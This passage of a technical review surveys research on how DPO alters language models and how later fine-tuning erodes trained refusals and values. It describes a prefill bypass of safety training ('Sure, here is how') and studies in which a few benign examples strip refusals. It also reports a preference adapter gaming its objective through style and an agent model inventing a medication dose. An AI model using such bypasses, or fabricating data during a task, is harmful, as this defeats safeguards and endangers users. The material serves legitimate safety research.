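| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium but only about 3% in Llama. Lee and colleagues happened to study GPT-2 Medium, the model that best fits their explanation.

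The last column covers every neuron whose change during DPO reduced toxicity. Yang and colleagues sort these into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation is usually positive or negative. Together the groups contain over half of all MLP neurons, about 240,000 in Llama, so the mechanism is less localised than "four groups" suggests. The remaining neurons changed in ways that increased toxicity, and leaving them out is probably why two models did better in the last column than after DPO itself.

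Selecting neurons because their changes reduced toxicity makes a good result likely. A further experiment avoided this problem by using no information from DPO. The researchers adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction the probe associated with less toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, though its text matched real Wikipedia passages somewhat less well. Tiny changes across the network can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

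### Which features a preference objective uses

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, such as a dash or flattery.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used such features to see what a preference objective rewards. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter at one layer to turn features up or down for each token. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, so the results don't come from DPO's own loss. Training penalised the size of the adapter's adjustments to the features but had no KL penalty to keep the model's answers close to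 its original ones.

An automated classifier then used descriptions of the features to identify those related to style (such as lists and punctuation) and those related to alignment (such as ethics and honesty). Its agreement with human labels was moderate to good. With the adapter, the share of active features related to style rose by 155% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 256% in the 9-billion-parameter model, while the share related to alignment fell by 44% and 54%, respectively. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's effect on each category and measured the preference loss again.

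| Preference loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, removing the style changes undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, while removing the alignment changes undid 1%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". The description fits the larger model less well, because removing the style changes there undid 21% of the improvement, and removing both categories left more than half of it intact.

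The adapter also made both models much worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller model's score dropped from 53.45 to 7.05 and the larger one's from 75.73 to zero. Ordinary SimPO, which updates all the weights, left the smaller model at 4.40 but the larger one at 77.78. The larger model's drop under the adapter therefore probably came from forcing the whole change through one layer's features, not from preference training itself. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that features useful for satisfying the preferences overlap with features needed for mathematics.

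Some of the lost points may be due to the format of the answers. The unmodified 9-billion-parameter model scored 33.86 on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives 25, and SimPO raised this to 58.24. Preference training probably didn't teach the model that much, so the scores likely depend partly on whether an answer has the expected format. But the adapter's answers were poor in other ways too. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. Training a new adapter without the style features restored the win rate only to 5.57% and the GSM8K score only to 18.57.

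The experiment is good evidence that a model can easily satisfy UltraFeedback's preferences through style, which fits with how little the dataset's pairs differ in values. It is weaker evidence about where DPO changes a model, because the adapter could act at only one layer and damaged the model far more than successful preference training does.

### Few weights changed, but not low rank

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if its stored value moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT typically left only 6–15% unchanged.

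The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. Repeating a DPO run with only those weights allowed to change left 94% of all the weights the same as in the full run, with benchmark scores at least as good. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance.

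Rounding may explain some of this. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes any change of less than 0.00006. At OLMo 3's DPO learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, AdamW would need roughly 60 steps in the same direction to move such a weight to the next value. At its SFT learning rate, a single step could be enough. Training may therefore have moved many of the "unchanged" weights by too little to change the stored value.

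Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the data. DPO changed few weights when the preference pairs resembled what the model would write anyway, but left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar. Some of these comparisons use models from different developers, so other settings may also have differed. The KL penalty seems to matter little, since a GRPO run left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

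The number of weights an update changes doesn't determine its rank, which is the number of independent directions it contains. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an update that changes only the diagonal affects 0.02% of the weights but has full rank, while adding the same number to every weight is an update of rank one. In the smaller Tulu 3, the updates averaged 99.8% of the maximum rank. Rank counts even very faint directions, so a few strong ones could still account for most of the change.

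### A few directions in the activations

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO leaves the model's internal beliefs unchanged and acts as a low-rank steering mechanism, shifting the activations much as adding a fixed vector would.

The reasoning is exact for a single choice between two words, as in the example of "No" and "Never", because the gap between their log-probabilities depends on how well the hidden embedding matches the difference between the two word vectors. But Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the direction of this difference changes with the words. In the invented pairs about eggs and cars, one direction separates "Seven" from "Great" and another separates "Yes" from "No". A single direction for the whole dataset is therefore an approximation, and it will work best for traits that recur across pairs.

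*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that one gradient step on a simple preference loss without a reference model is equivalent to adding a steering vector at each layer. DPO's first step should point in the same direction, because every preference pair starts with the same weight. The proof covers only the very start of training. A real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the direction can change during them.

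Some experiments also support this. Lee and colleagues found that DPO shifted GPT-2's residual stream in a consistent direction across prompts. The persona vectors that helped predict side effects between values are also single directions. The LessWrong post *alignment may be localized* describes copying activations from a preference-tuned model into its base model. The effect clustered around the middle layers, and a low-rank reconstruction kept nearly all of it. This is compatible with weight changes in every layer, because layers can contribute very unequally to the final answer. However, this is one small experiment, and its author calls it limited.

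### The first tokens of an answer

A change can also be shallow in that it mainly affects the beginning of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues this about the safety training of Llama 2 and Gemma, which was not DPO alone. If a model almost always opens its reply to a dangerous request with "I can't", the rest of the refusal follows naturally, so training may have barely changed the probabilities of later words. Someone who starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is how" therefore bypasses the part that training changed.

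This kind of shallowness is about where in the text behaviour changes, so it does not depend on how many weights changed or in how many directions. Training could change every weight and still alter the model's behaviour only in the first five tokens.

DPO's loss covers every token of both answers, so it doesn't restrict the effect to the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version also resisted supplied openings better.

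The study calls this deeper alignment, but "stronger" may be more accurate. With staged training, suppression was about three times as large over the whole answer and 2.7 times as large at positions 20–100. Staged training therefore seems to have strengthened the effect throughout the answer without shifting it towards later tokens.

Even when the effect on the text is shallow, the model may still represent harm later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart from these activations, increasingly so as the answer went on, but the model wasn't using this information to stop. The signal was much less clear at the ordinary words of the answer.

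### Is a small change easier to undo?

Yang and colleagues conclude that small disruptions anywhere in a network could bring toxicity back. They inferred this from how thinly DPO spreads its changes and didn't test it by training the models further. A thin spread could also protect the change. Suppose that 240,000 neurons each contribute one unit to a reduction in toxicity. If later training randomly raises or lowers each contribution by one unit, the total will typically change by about $\sqrt{240{,}000}$, or 490 units, which is 0.2% of the reduction. If it lowers every contribution by one unit, the reduction disappears. Later training isn't random, so the outcome depends on whether the new data pushes consistently against the old change.

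SFT usually changes 85–94% of a model's weights, so SFT after DPO will alter most of the weights that DPO changed, but it may not return them to their earlier values. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates like DPO's help a model keep its pretrained abilities, but they did not test how long DPO's own effects last.

Other researchers have shown that safety training is easy to reverse deliberately. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that reversed it by removing a targeted 3% of a model's parameters. Lee and colleagues cite others that needed as few as 100 fine-tuning examples. These results don't establish that the safety training was fragile because the change it made was small or shallow, since a larger change might have been just as easy to reverse.

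*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares a weaker change with a stronger one, but it tests depth by measuring resistance to supplied response openings. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* is more relevant to later training because it proposes a fine-tuning loss that protects the first few tokens from change. If that loss worked, it would show that those tokens matter, but not that deeper preferences last longer. To test that, researchers would need to train two models to behave equally well, one with a shallow change and one with a deep change, and then fine-tune both on the same unrelated data.

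## Later supervised fine-tuning on unrelated data

Later SFT can weaken a preference even if the new data never mentions it. The effect depends on how the new answers differ from those the model would have written itself. Refusals of harmful requests have been measured most, and ordinary instruction data can erode them within a hundred examples. There is less evidence about styles and opinions, and hardly any of it concerns traits that a model learned through DPO.

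### What one training step does to an old preference

Suppose a user fine-tunes a DPO-trained model on new prompts and answers. The margin $h$ of an old preference pair still measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer since the reference model. The SFT loss doesn't contain $h$, but both depend on the same weights. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss, so for a small step

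$$\Delta h \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta h \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients are aligned, zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and negative when they are opposed. Because of the minus sign, aligned gradients weaken the preference and opposed gradients strengthen it.

A simplified model shows what determines the sign. Give each answer a list of features $\phi$, such as its brevity and its subject, and let the model score answers by a weighted sum of these features. The formula becomes

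$$\Delta h \approx \eta\,(\phi_w - \phi_l)\cdot(\phi_{\mathrm{new}} - \bar\phi)$$

where $\phi_w$ and $\phi_l$ belong to the chosen and rejected answers, $\phi_{\mathrm{new}}$ belongs to the answer in the new data, and $\bar\phi$ is the average over the answers that the model currently gives to the new prompt. The old preference gets stronger if the new answers differ from the model's own in the same way that the chosen answer differed from the rejected one.

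In the pair about boiling an egg, the chosen answer was the brief one. Let its brevity be +1 and that of the chatty answer −1, and suppose the two answers share no other relevant features with maths. The user now trains on maths problems, for which the model's own solutions have an average brevity of 0. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step has these effects:

| New maths answers | Brevity | Gradients | Dot product | Change in $h$ |
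|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | +1 | opposed | −2 | +0.02 |
| As long as the model's own | 0 | orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| Long-winded | −1 | aligned | +2 | −0.02 |

Training on terse maths solutions therefore also teaches the model to give shorter answers about eggs, because the same weights control length in both. The two answers about cars differ mainly in stance. Maths solutions resemble neither stance, so the dot product for that pair should be close to zero.

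The push on brevity fades as the model learns to write solutions of the new length. Later SFT therefore pulls a style towards its level in the new data, which may be above or below its level before DPO. However, the SFT loss does nothing to restore $h$ if it falls. DPO gives more weight to a pair whose margin shrinks, but during SFT the model can lose the preference entirely without affecting the loss.

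The formula is only an approximation for small steps of plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the update to each weight, so $h$ can fall even when the two gradients are orthogonal. For example, if the gradient of $h$ is (1, −0.1) and that of the loss is (0.1, 1), their dot product is zero, but AdamW's first step lowers both weights by about $\eta$, and $h$ falls by about $0.9\eta$.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of a style spreading to other topics. The researchers fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. Some of the models then answered open questions about dangerous activities with a single character or word.

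### Alternating between DPO and SFT

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied what happens when DPO and SFT follow one another. They argue that each stage improves its own loss at the expense of the other, so a sequence of stages ends up with a poor compromise. They define the best compromise as the model that minimises

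$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the preferences.

For a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features, they prove that on some datasets DPO followed by SFT never gets close to this minimum, whatever the value of $\lambda$ and however long both stages run. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such datasets are common.

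The obvious alternative is to compute both losses at every step and train on their weighted sum, which the researchers call Mix. It is expensive because the computer has to hold the calculations for both losses at once. They propose two cheaper methods:

- ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each step, DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. Fernando and colleagues prove that its expected distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero, at a rate of about $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.
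- MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above the lowest value it reached in a separate run, weights the two gaps by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and trains on whichever is larger. To save time, it can make a full comparison only every so many steps. When it did so only once in 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the two goals.

Both methods let DPO repair the damage when SFT weakens a preference. Suppose that each SFT step lowers $h$ by 0.027 and each DPO step raises it by $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, with β = 0.1. If the two alternate, $h$ settles at about 10, where the two changes cancel. If 500 SFT steps come after DPO instead, $h$ falls by 13.5. The real fall would be smaller, because each SFT step lowers $h$ by less as the model learns the new data.

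Researchers tested the effect of SFT after DPO on Pythia 1B and Llama 3 8B, using LoRA. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, and the SFT data came from a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. In Pythia, the DPO loss rose again during SFT. The final model was biased towards the SFT objective even after five times as much DPO as SFT.

For Llama, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with answers from the HH-RLHF test set. The researchers also measured knowledge with MMLU. The three columns for each test are for SFT-to-DPO ratios of 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3 in the sequential runs, and for $\lambda$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the other runs.

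| Method | Win rate, 3:1 | 2:2 | 1:3 | MMLU, 3:1 | 2:2 | 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Mix | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

ALRIGHT's win rate was 20 to 31 points higher than sequential training's. On MMLU, each of Fernando and colleagues' two methods scored below sequential training at one of the three settings, although they write that their methods consistently beat the others there.

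Mix increased running time by over 50% and GPU use by over 35% on Pythia. On Llama, it increased running time by up to 58% and GPU use by up to 7%. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT needed little more computation than sequential training, although MAXRIGHT first needs the separate runs that estimate the lowest value of each loss.

The large difference in win rates is good evidence that joint training can produce better answers, but weaker evidence about how much of a DPO preference later SFT removes. The researchers don't give the win rate of a model straight after DPO, so we can't calculate how much of the preference persisted. They also don't state in the main text which stage came first in the sequential Llama runs. The win rate dropped from 65.62 to 59.38 when the ratio of SFT to DPO went from 2:2 to 1:3, although more DPO and less SFT should have helped if forgetting DPO were the whole problem.

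The joint methods also require the preference pairs and the reference model during fine-tuning. A developer who controls the whole process has both, but a law firm that downloads a finished model may not have either.

### The missing experiment

To test persistence directly, researchers could use DPO to teach a model one style or opinion, then fine-tune copies of it on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 unrelated examples and measure the trait each time, alongside a control without DPO. No published study appears to have done this. The test would not be difficult, because the OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after DPO are public.

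The available studies differ from this design in how the model first learned the trait. Released models usually learn to refuse through both SFT and preference training. Llama 3's developers, for example, used SFT followed by DPO. In other experiments, researchers taught values through synthetic documents or during pretraining. These results show what later SFT can do to a learned trait, but how long a trait lasts may depend on how the model learned it.

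### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi et al. reported that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, made models refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the data contained no harmful instructions. In 2024, He et al. presented evidence that some harmless examples weaken earlier safety training more than others because their gradients conflict with it. Most later work starts from these two findings.

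Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with different amounts of fine-tuning data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned the released instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or using LoRA. They gave the models harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were unsafe. The figures are averages of two runs.

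| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 71.7 |

When all the weights could change, most refusals disappeared after training on 100 examples, and training on 5,000 removed no more. But this training also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's final MMLU score is close to the 25 expected from guessing, which is too low for the model to be useful. The LoRA results are more informative about ordinary use, because both models kept most of their knowledge. Llama still lost many of its refusals, though more gradually, while Qwen lost very few. The LoRA runs also used a different learning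 rate and batch size, so LoRA may not be the only cause of the slower loss.

More safety training beforehand did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 256 extra safety examples through SFT, which reduced unsafe answers to zero. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples with all weights trainable, the rate was 85.7%, higher than for the released model. With 10,000 extra safety examples instead of 256, it was 59.6%. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies the effect of when a model first sees its fine-tuning data, likewise found that two models with equal capability scores after training can differ greatly after further fine-tuning.

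Harmless data probably affects refusals so much more than it affects knowledge because nearly every answer in an instruction dataset does what the user asked. Training on this data therefore consistently pushes a model that sometimes refuses towards compliance, with no examples of refusal to counteract it. In terms of the simplified model, the answers are opposed to refusals in manner, even though their topics are unrelated to harmful requests.

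Guo and colleagues doubt that conflicting gradients are the main cause. They used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by conflict, and trained Llama on 100 low-conflict examples from each ranking. In five of six comparisons, the model gave fewer unsafe answers than after training on random examples, but at least 52% of its answers were unsafe in every case. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

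This is consistent with the first-order account. The least conflicting examples in Alpaca still show an assistant complying, so they may lower the margin for refusals. The first ranking also measured similarity to the gradient of harmful data, which is only a proxy for the effect on refusals. A full fine-tuning run also goes well beyond the small steps for which the formula holds.

#### Lost or overruled

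The models still seem to recognise harmful requests. In *DataShield* (2026), activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate after benign fine-tuning, but the models had become more inclined to comply. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they converted Llama's intermediate activations into word scores. Scores for words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose more.

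They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and reported that copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. The final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them mostly copies the safe model's choice and can't show where in the network the damage arose.

Better evidence comes from how easily refusals returned. After the 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero. In the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, starting each answer with a short apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Part of this drop comes from the method itself, because an apology naturally leads to a refusal.

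#### How general the loss is

Other studies confirm that the loss also occurs with datasets other than Alpaca and without full fine-tuning. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on the school maths problems of GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly substantially raised harmfulness scores, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 32B, so the largest model was not the safest.

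Vishnubhotla and colleagues report more reassuring results. They used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and tested safety after each of five passes through the data. Safety usually declined in the first one or two passes and then improved. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer, and only the 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe on average. The last checkpoints were generally also the most accurate on the new task, so users would be most likely to keep them.

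The type of data may explain part of the disagreement with Guo and colleagues. Alpaca consists of open-ended requests, which resemble harmful requests in form more than science questions do. The choice of safety measure also matters. Llama Guard, the model that judged harmfulness, labelled many meaningless one-character answers as unsafe, so a failure to answer could look like a loss of safety. For models trained on Alpaca, its labels also differed from those of a second judge, which checked only whether the model had refused. A study with one safety score and one checkpoint could therefore report anything from a collapse in safety to no change.

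### Values taught through documents

Animal welfare is a useful test because ordinary instruction data rarely mentions it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on about 2,500 compassionate answers to questions. They then tuned both copies on ordinary instruction data without animal content. A judge model scored both copies' answers on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management.

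| Compassion taught through | Before instruction tuning | After 2,500 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The advantage of the documents shrank from 36 points to 6 and then to less than 1, but the scores don't show instruction tuning steadily erasing the value. The first model lost 29 points during the first 2,500 examples and regained 4 during the next 2,500. The second model gained 10 points during that second set of examples, which closed the rest of the gap.

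Some of this improvement may have little to do with compassion. In a separate test, instruction tuning without animal content raised the pretrained Llama's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, presumably because the model got better at answering questions. A control with the same instruction tuning but no compassion training would be needed to show how much of the 52.2% comes from the documents.

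In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a better control, a model trained on similar documents about urban density. The model trained on animal welfare documents was more compassionate towards humans than this control, and the difference remained after instruction tuning. An effect can therefore persist even if it no longer appears on another measure.

#### Helpfulness data and code

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tests whether the subject of the later data matters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on similar documents, using 5,000 examples from either Dolly (general requests) or Magicoder (programming tasks). All other settings were the same. The model scored 60.2% on 30 English ANIMA questions before this fine-tuning, 35.7% after Dolly and 65.2% after Magicoder. The increase after Magicoder was too small to distinguish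 from chance.

This pattern fits the first-order account, since code has little in common with advice about animals. The effect also appeared in other languages, although all the training data was in English. On the non-English questions, the score fell from 38.6% to 22.9% after Dolly and rose to 48.6% after Magicoder.

However, fine-tuning on Dolly may have damaged more than compassion. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model avoids attributing feelings to things that plainly have none. Scores on these questions fell from 56% to 22% after Dolly and rose to 78% after Magicoder. Some of the apparent change in values could also be a change in style, such as answer length. In one published example about controlling wild horses, the Dolly model gives a few sentences on culling, fencing and permits, while the Magicoder model lists several options with their drawbacks.

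Seawell and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on Dolly weakened general moral reasoning in English, with a score of 46.4% compared with 71.9% for Magicoder. But in their multilingual run of the test, the difference on the same 67 English questions was only 2.8 points. The animal compassion result is more reliable because it held up when they repeated it. The experiment used only two types of data, so it can't show whether code was protective or Dolly was unusually harmful.

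### Do refusals fade faster than values?

The 25-point fall on ANIMA and the 39-point rise in unsafe answers can't be compared fairly, because they come from different models, data and scales, and neither experiment measured the trait before the original training.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by tracking both in the same models. They pretrained several 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For some of the models, they added short reflections to about a tenth of the documents, written in the first person of an ethical assistant. They then gave all the models SFT that included examples of refusals, and finally trained them on 60,000 chemistry examples.

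The share of direct requests for harmful content that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Scores for following the assistant's constitution and for avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas also fell. The models that had seen the reflections from the start of pretraining still had the best values, but they had no clear advantage in refusing harmful requests. Replaying a small amount of safety data alongside the chemistry data prevented most of the decline in both values and refusals.

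The result suggests that refusals were more fragile, but it doesn't establish a rate. Minder and colleagues measured values by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, but tested refusals on answers the models wrote freely. They also had to change how they scored values after the chemistry training, because the models could no longer reply with a single letter. The models had also learned the two traits differently, with the reflections appearing in 51 million documents and the SFT data containing about 30,000 safety prompts.

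The first-order account suggests that the new data may matter more than the kind of trait. Every answer has a length and a format, so any SFT dataset trains style to some extent. Nearly every answer in ordinary instruction data complies, so training on it mostly pushes the model towards refusing less. Few answers take a side on immigration, so opinions should change more slowly unless the data contains relevant examples, such as WildChat's many neutral answers and refusals. Testing this prediction would require the missing experiment with all three traits in one model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examined a separate case, later training on a second set of preferences, and found partial and uneven losses.

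### Answers that change while the average stays the same

Suppose a DPO-trained model supports 60 of 100 proposals, and after fine-tuning on unrelated data it again supports 60. The average hasn't changed, so its persistence is 1. But the model may have stopped supporting 20 of the original 60 and started supporting 20 others. It would then no longer give a third of its original supportive answers, which matters to anyone who relies on its answer to a particular question.

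In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for knowledge. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of all questions whose answer goes from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, is the share whose answer goes from wrong to right. Average accuracy changes by $BT - F$, so it stays the same whenever the two are equal, however large they are.

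Lucky guesses can produce changes without any loss of knowledge. To correct for this, the researchers assume that a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the $k$ options at random. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the forgetting expected from guessing alone is

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

With four options, an accuracy of 80% before and 70% after gives 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%. If 10% of all answers went from right to wrong, about 8% is genuine forgetting. (Harmon and colleagues give 6% for this example, which doesn't match their formula.)

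They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each from before and after a stage of training. When the starting model was already instruction-tuned, further training on small sets of reasoning examples caused little forgetting or improvement. Larger datasets had mixed effects. These results concern facts and skills, so they don't imply that preferences are equally stable. Harmon and colleagues class the forgetting found by Fernando and colleagues as low, citing a difference of about 2% on MMLU. But win rates in the same experiment differed by 20 points or more.

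A model may give different answers to the same question even without further training. If it supports a proposal 60% of the time, two separate answers will disagree in 48% of cases. Researchers should therefore ask each question many times and compare the rates. For a rate of 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five answers per question, the number used in *Value Drifts*, and 7 with 50 answers. Testing the unchanged model twice would also show how many apparent changes are due to chance.

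In the animal-compassion experiment, the average score after training on code was about the same as before, which Seawell and colleagues take as a sign that the value had survived. But the score rose on 13 of the 30 questions, fell on 11 and stayed the same on 6. Each score is based on three answers, and nobody tested the original model a second time, so it is unclear how many of those 24 changes came from the training.

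## Later training that carries its own preferences

A second round of DPO tends to add new preferences to the old ones rather than replace them. Opposing preferences can cancel out, and repeated ones can build up well beyond what a single round would produce. Later SFT, by contrast, pulls the model towards the mix of answers in the new data, whatever the model preferred before.

### Adding one preference to another

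The derivation of DPO shows why preferences add up. At the optimum, the first stage multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r_1/\beta}$, where $r_1$ is the reward implied by the first set of pairs. If the second stage uses the resulting model as its reference, it multiplies the probabilities again, by $e^{r_2/\beta}$:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

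The order of the two stages does not affect this result. Suppose a model is equally likely to ask a question before acting or to act at once. One set of pairs favours asking by two points, and another favours acting by one point. With β = 1, the log-odds of asking go from 0 to 2 and then to 1, so the model ends up asking 73% of the time. If the stages are swapped, the log-odds go from 0 to −1 and then to 1, so the model still ends up asking 73% of the time.

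SFT has no reference model. Its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. If the second stage were SFT on data in which the assistant asks first in half the answers, the optimum would be to ask first 50% of the time, regardless of the first stage.

Real runs usually stop before the optimum, so order can still matter. The formula is useful mainly as a baseline for judging experimental results.

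### Safety first, helpfulness second

Plaut ran two rounds of DPO on models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a hospital's record system. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user tells the agent to increase a patient's metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it in the records, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

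Plaut originally planned to test whether helpfulness training would make safe models unsafe. But the open models he tried usually acted at the first opportunity and scored poorly on safety from the start, so he had to train them to be safe first.

To make the preference pairs, he had 27 models attempt every task. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. A pair needed a gap of two points on the relevant score. This produced 10,000 to 13,400 pairs for each combination of judge and goal.

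Plaut then used LoRA to train four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, with three random splits. The judge that graded a model was never the one whose scores the model had learned from. In the second round, the model from the first round served as both the starting point and the reference model. These are the average scores at β = 0.05, over all four models and both judges:

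| DPO on | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut calculates the persistence of safety by comparing it with a model trained only on helpfulness:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S, H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

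Here $S, H$ means safety training followed by helpfulness training. In the table, safety training led helpfulness training by 0.91 points, and 0.76 points of that gap remained after the second round. Averaged over the four models, 84% of the safety gain remained, both at β = 0.05 and at β = 0.1. (An earlier version of the paper, with three models, reported 90% and 94%.) Measuring from the original models instead gives 86% and 84%, so the choice of baseline hardly matters here.

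In the reverse order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1. But the two orders produced similar final scores, 2.24 and 2.13 for safety and 1.62 and 1.58 for helpfulness, which is close to what the additive formula predicts. The small surviving gain therefore may not mean that safety training lasts and helpfulness training doesn't.

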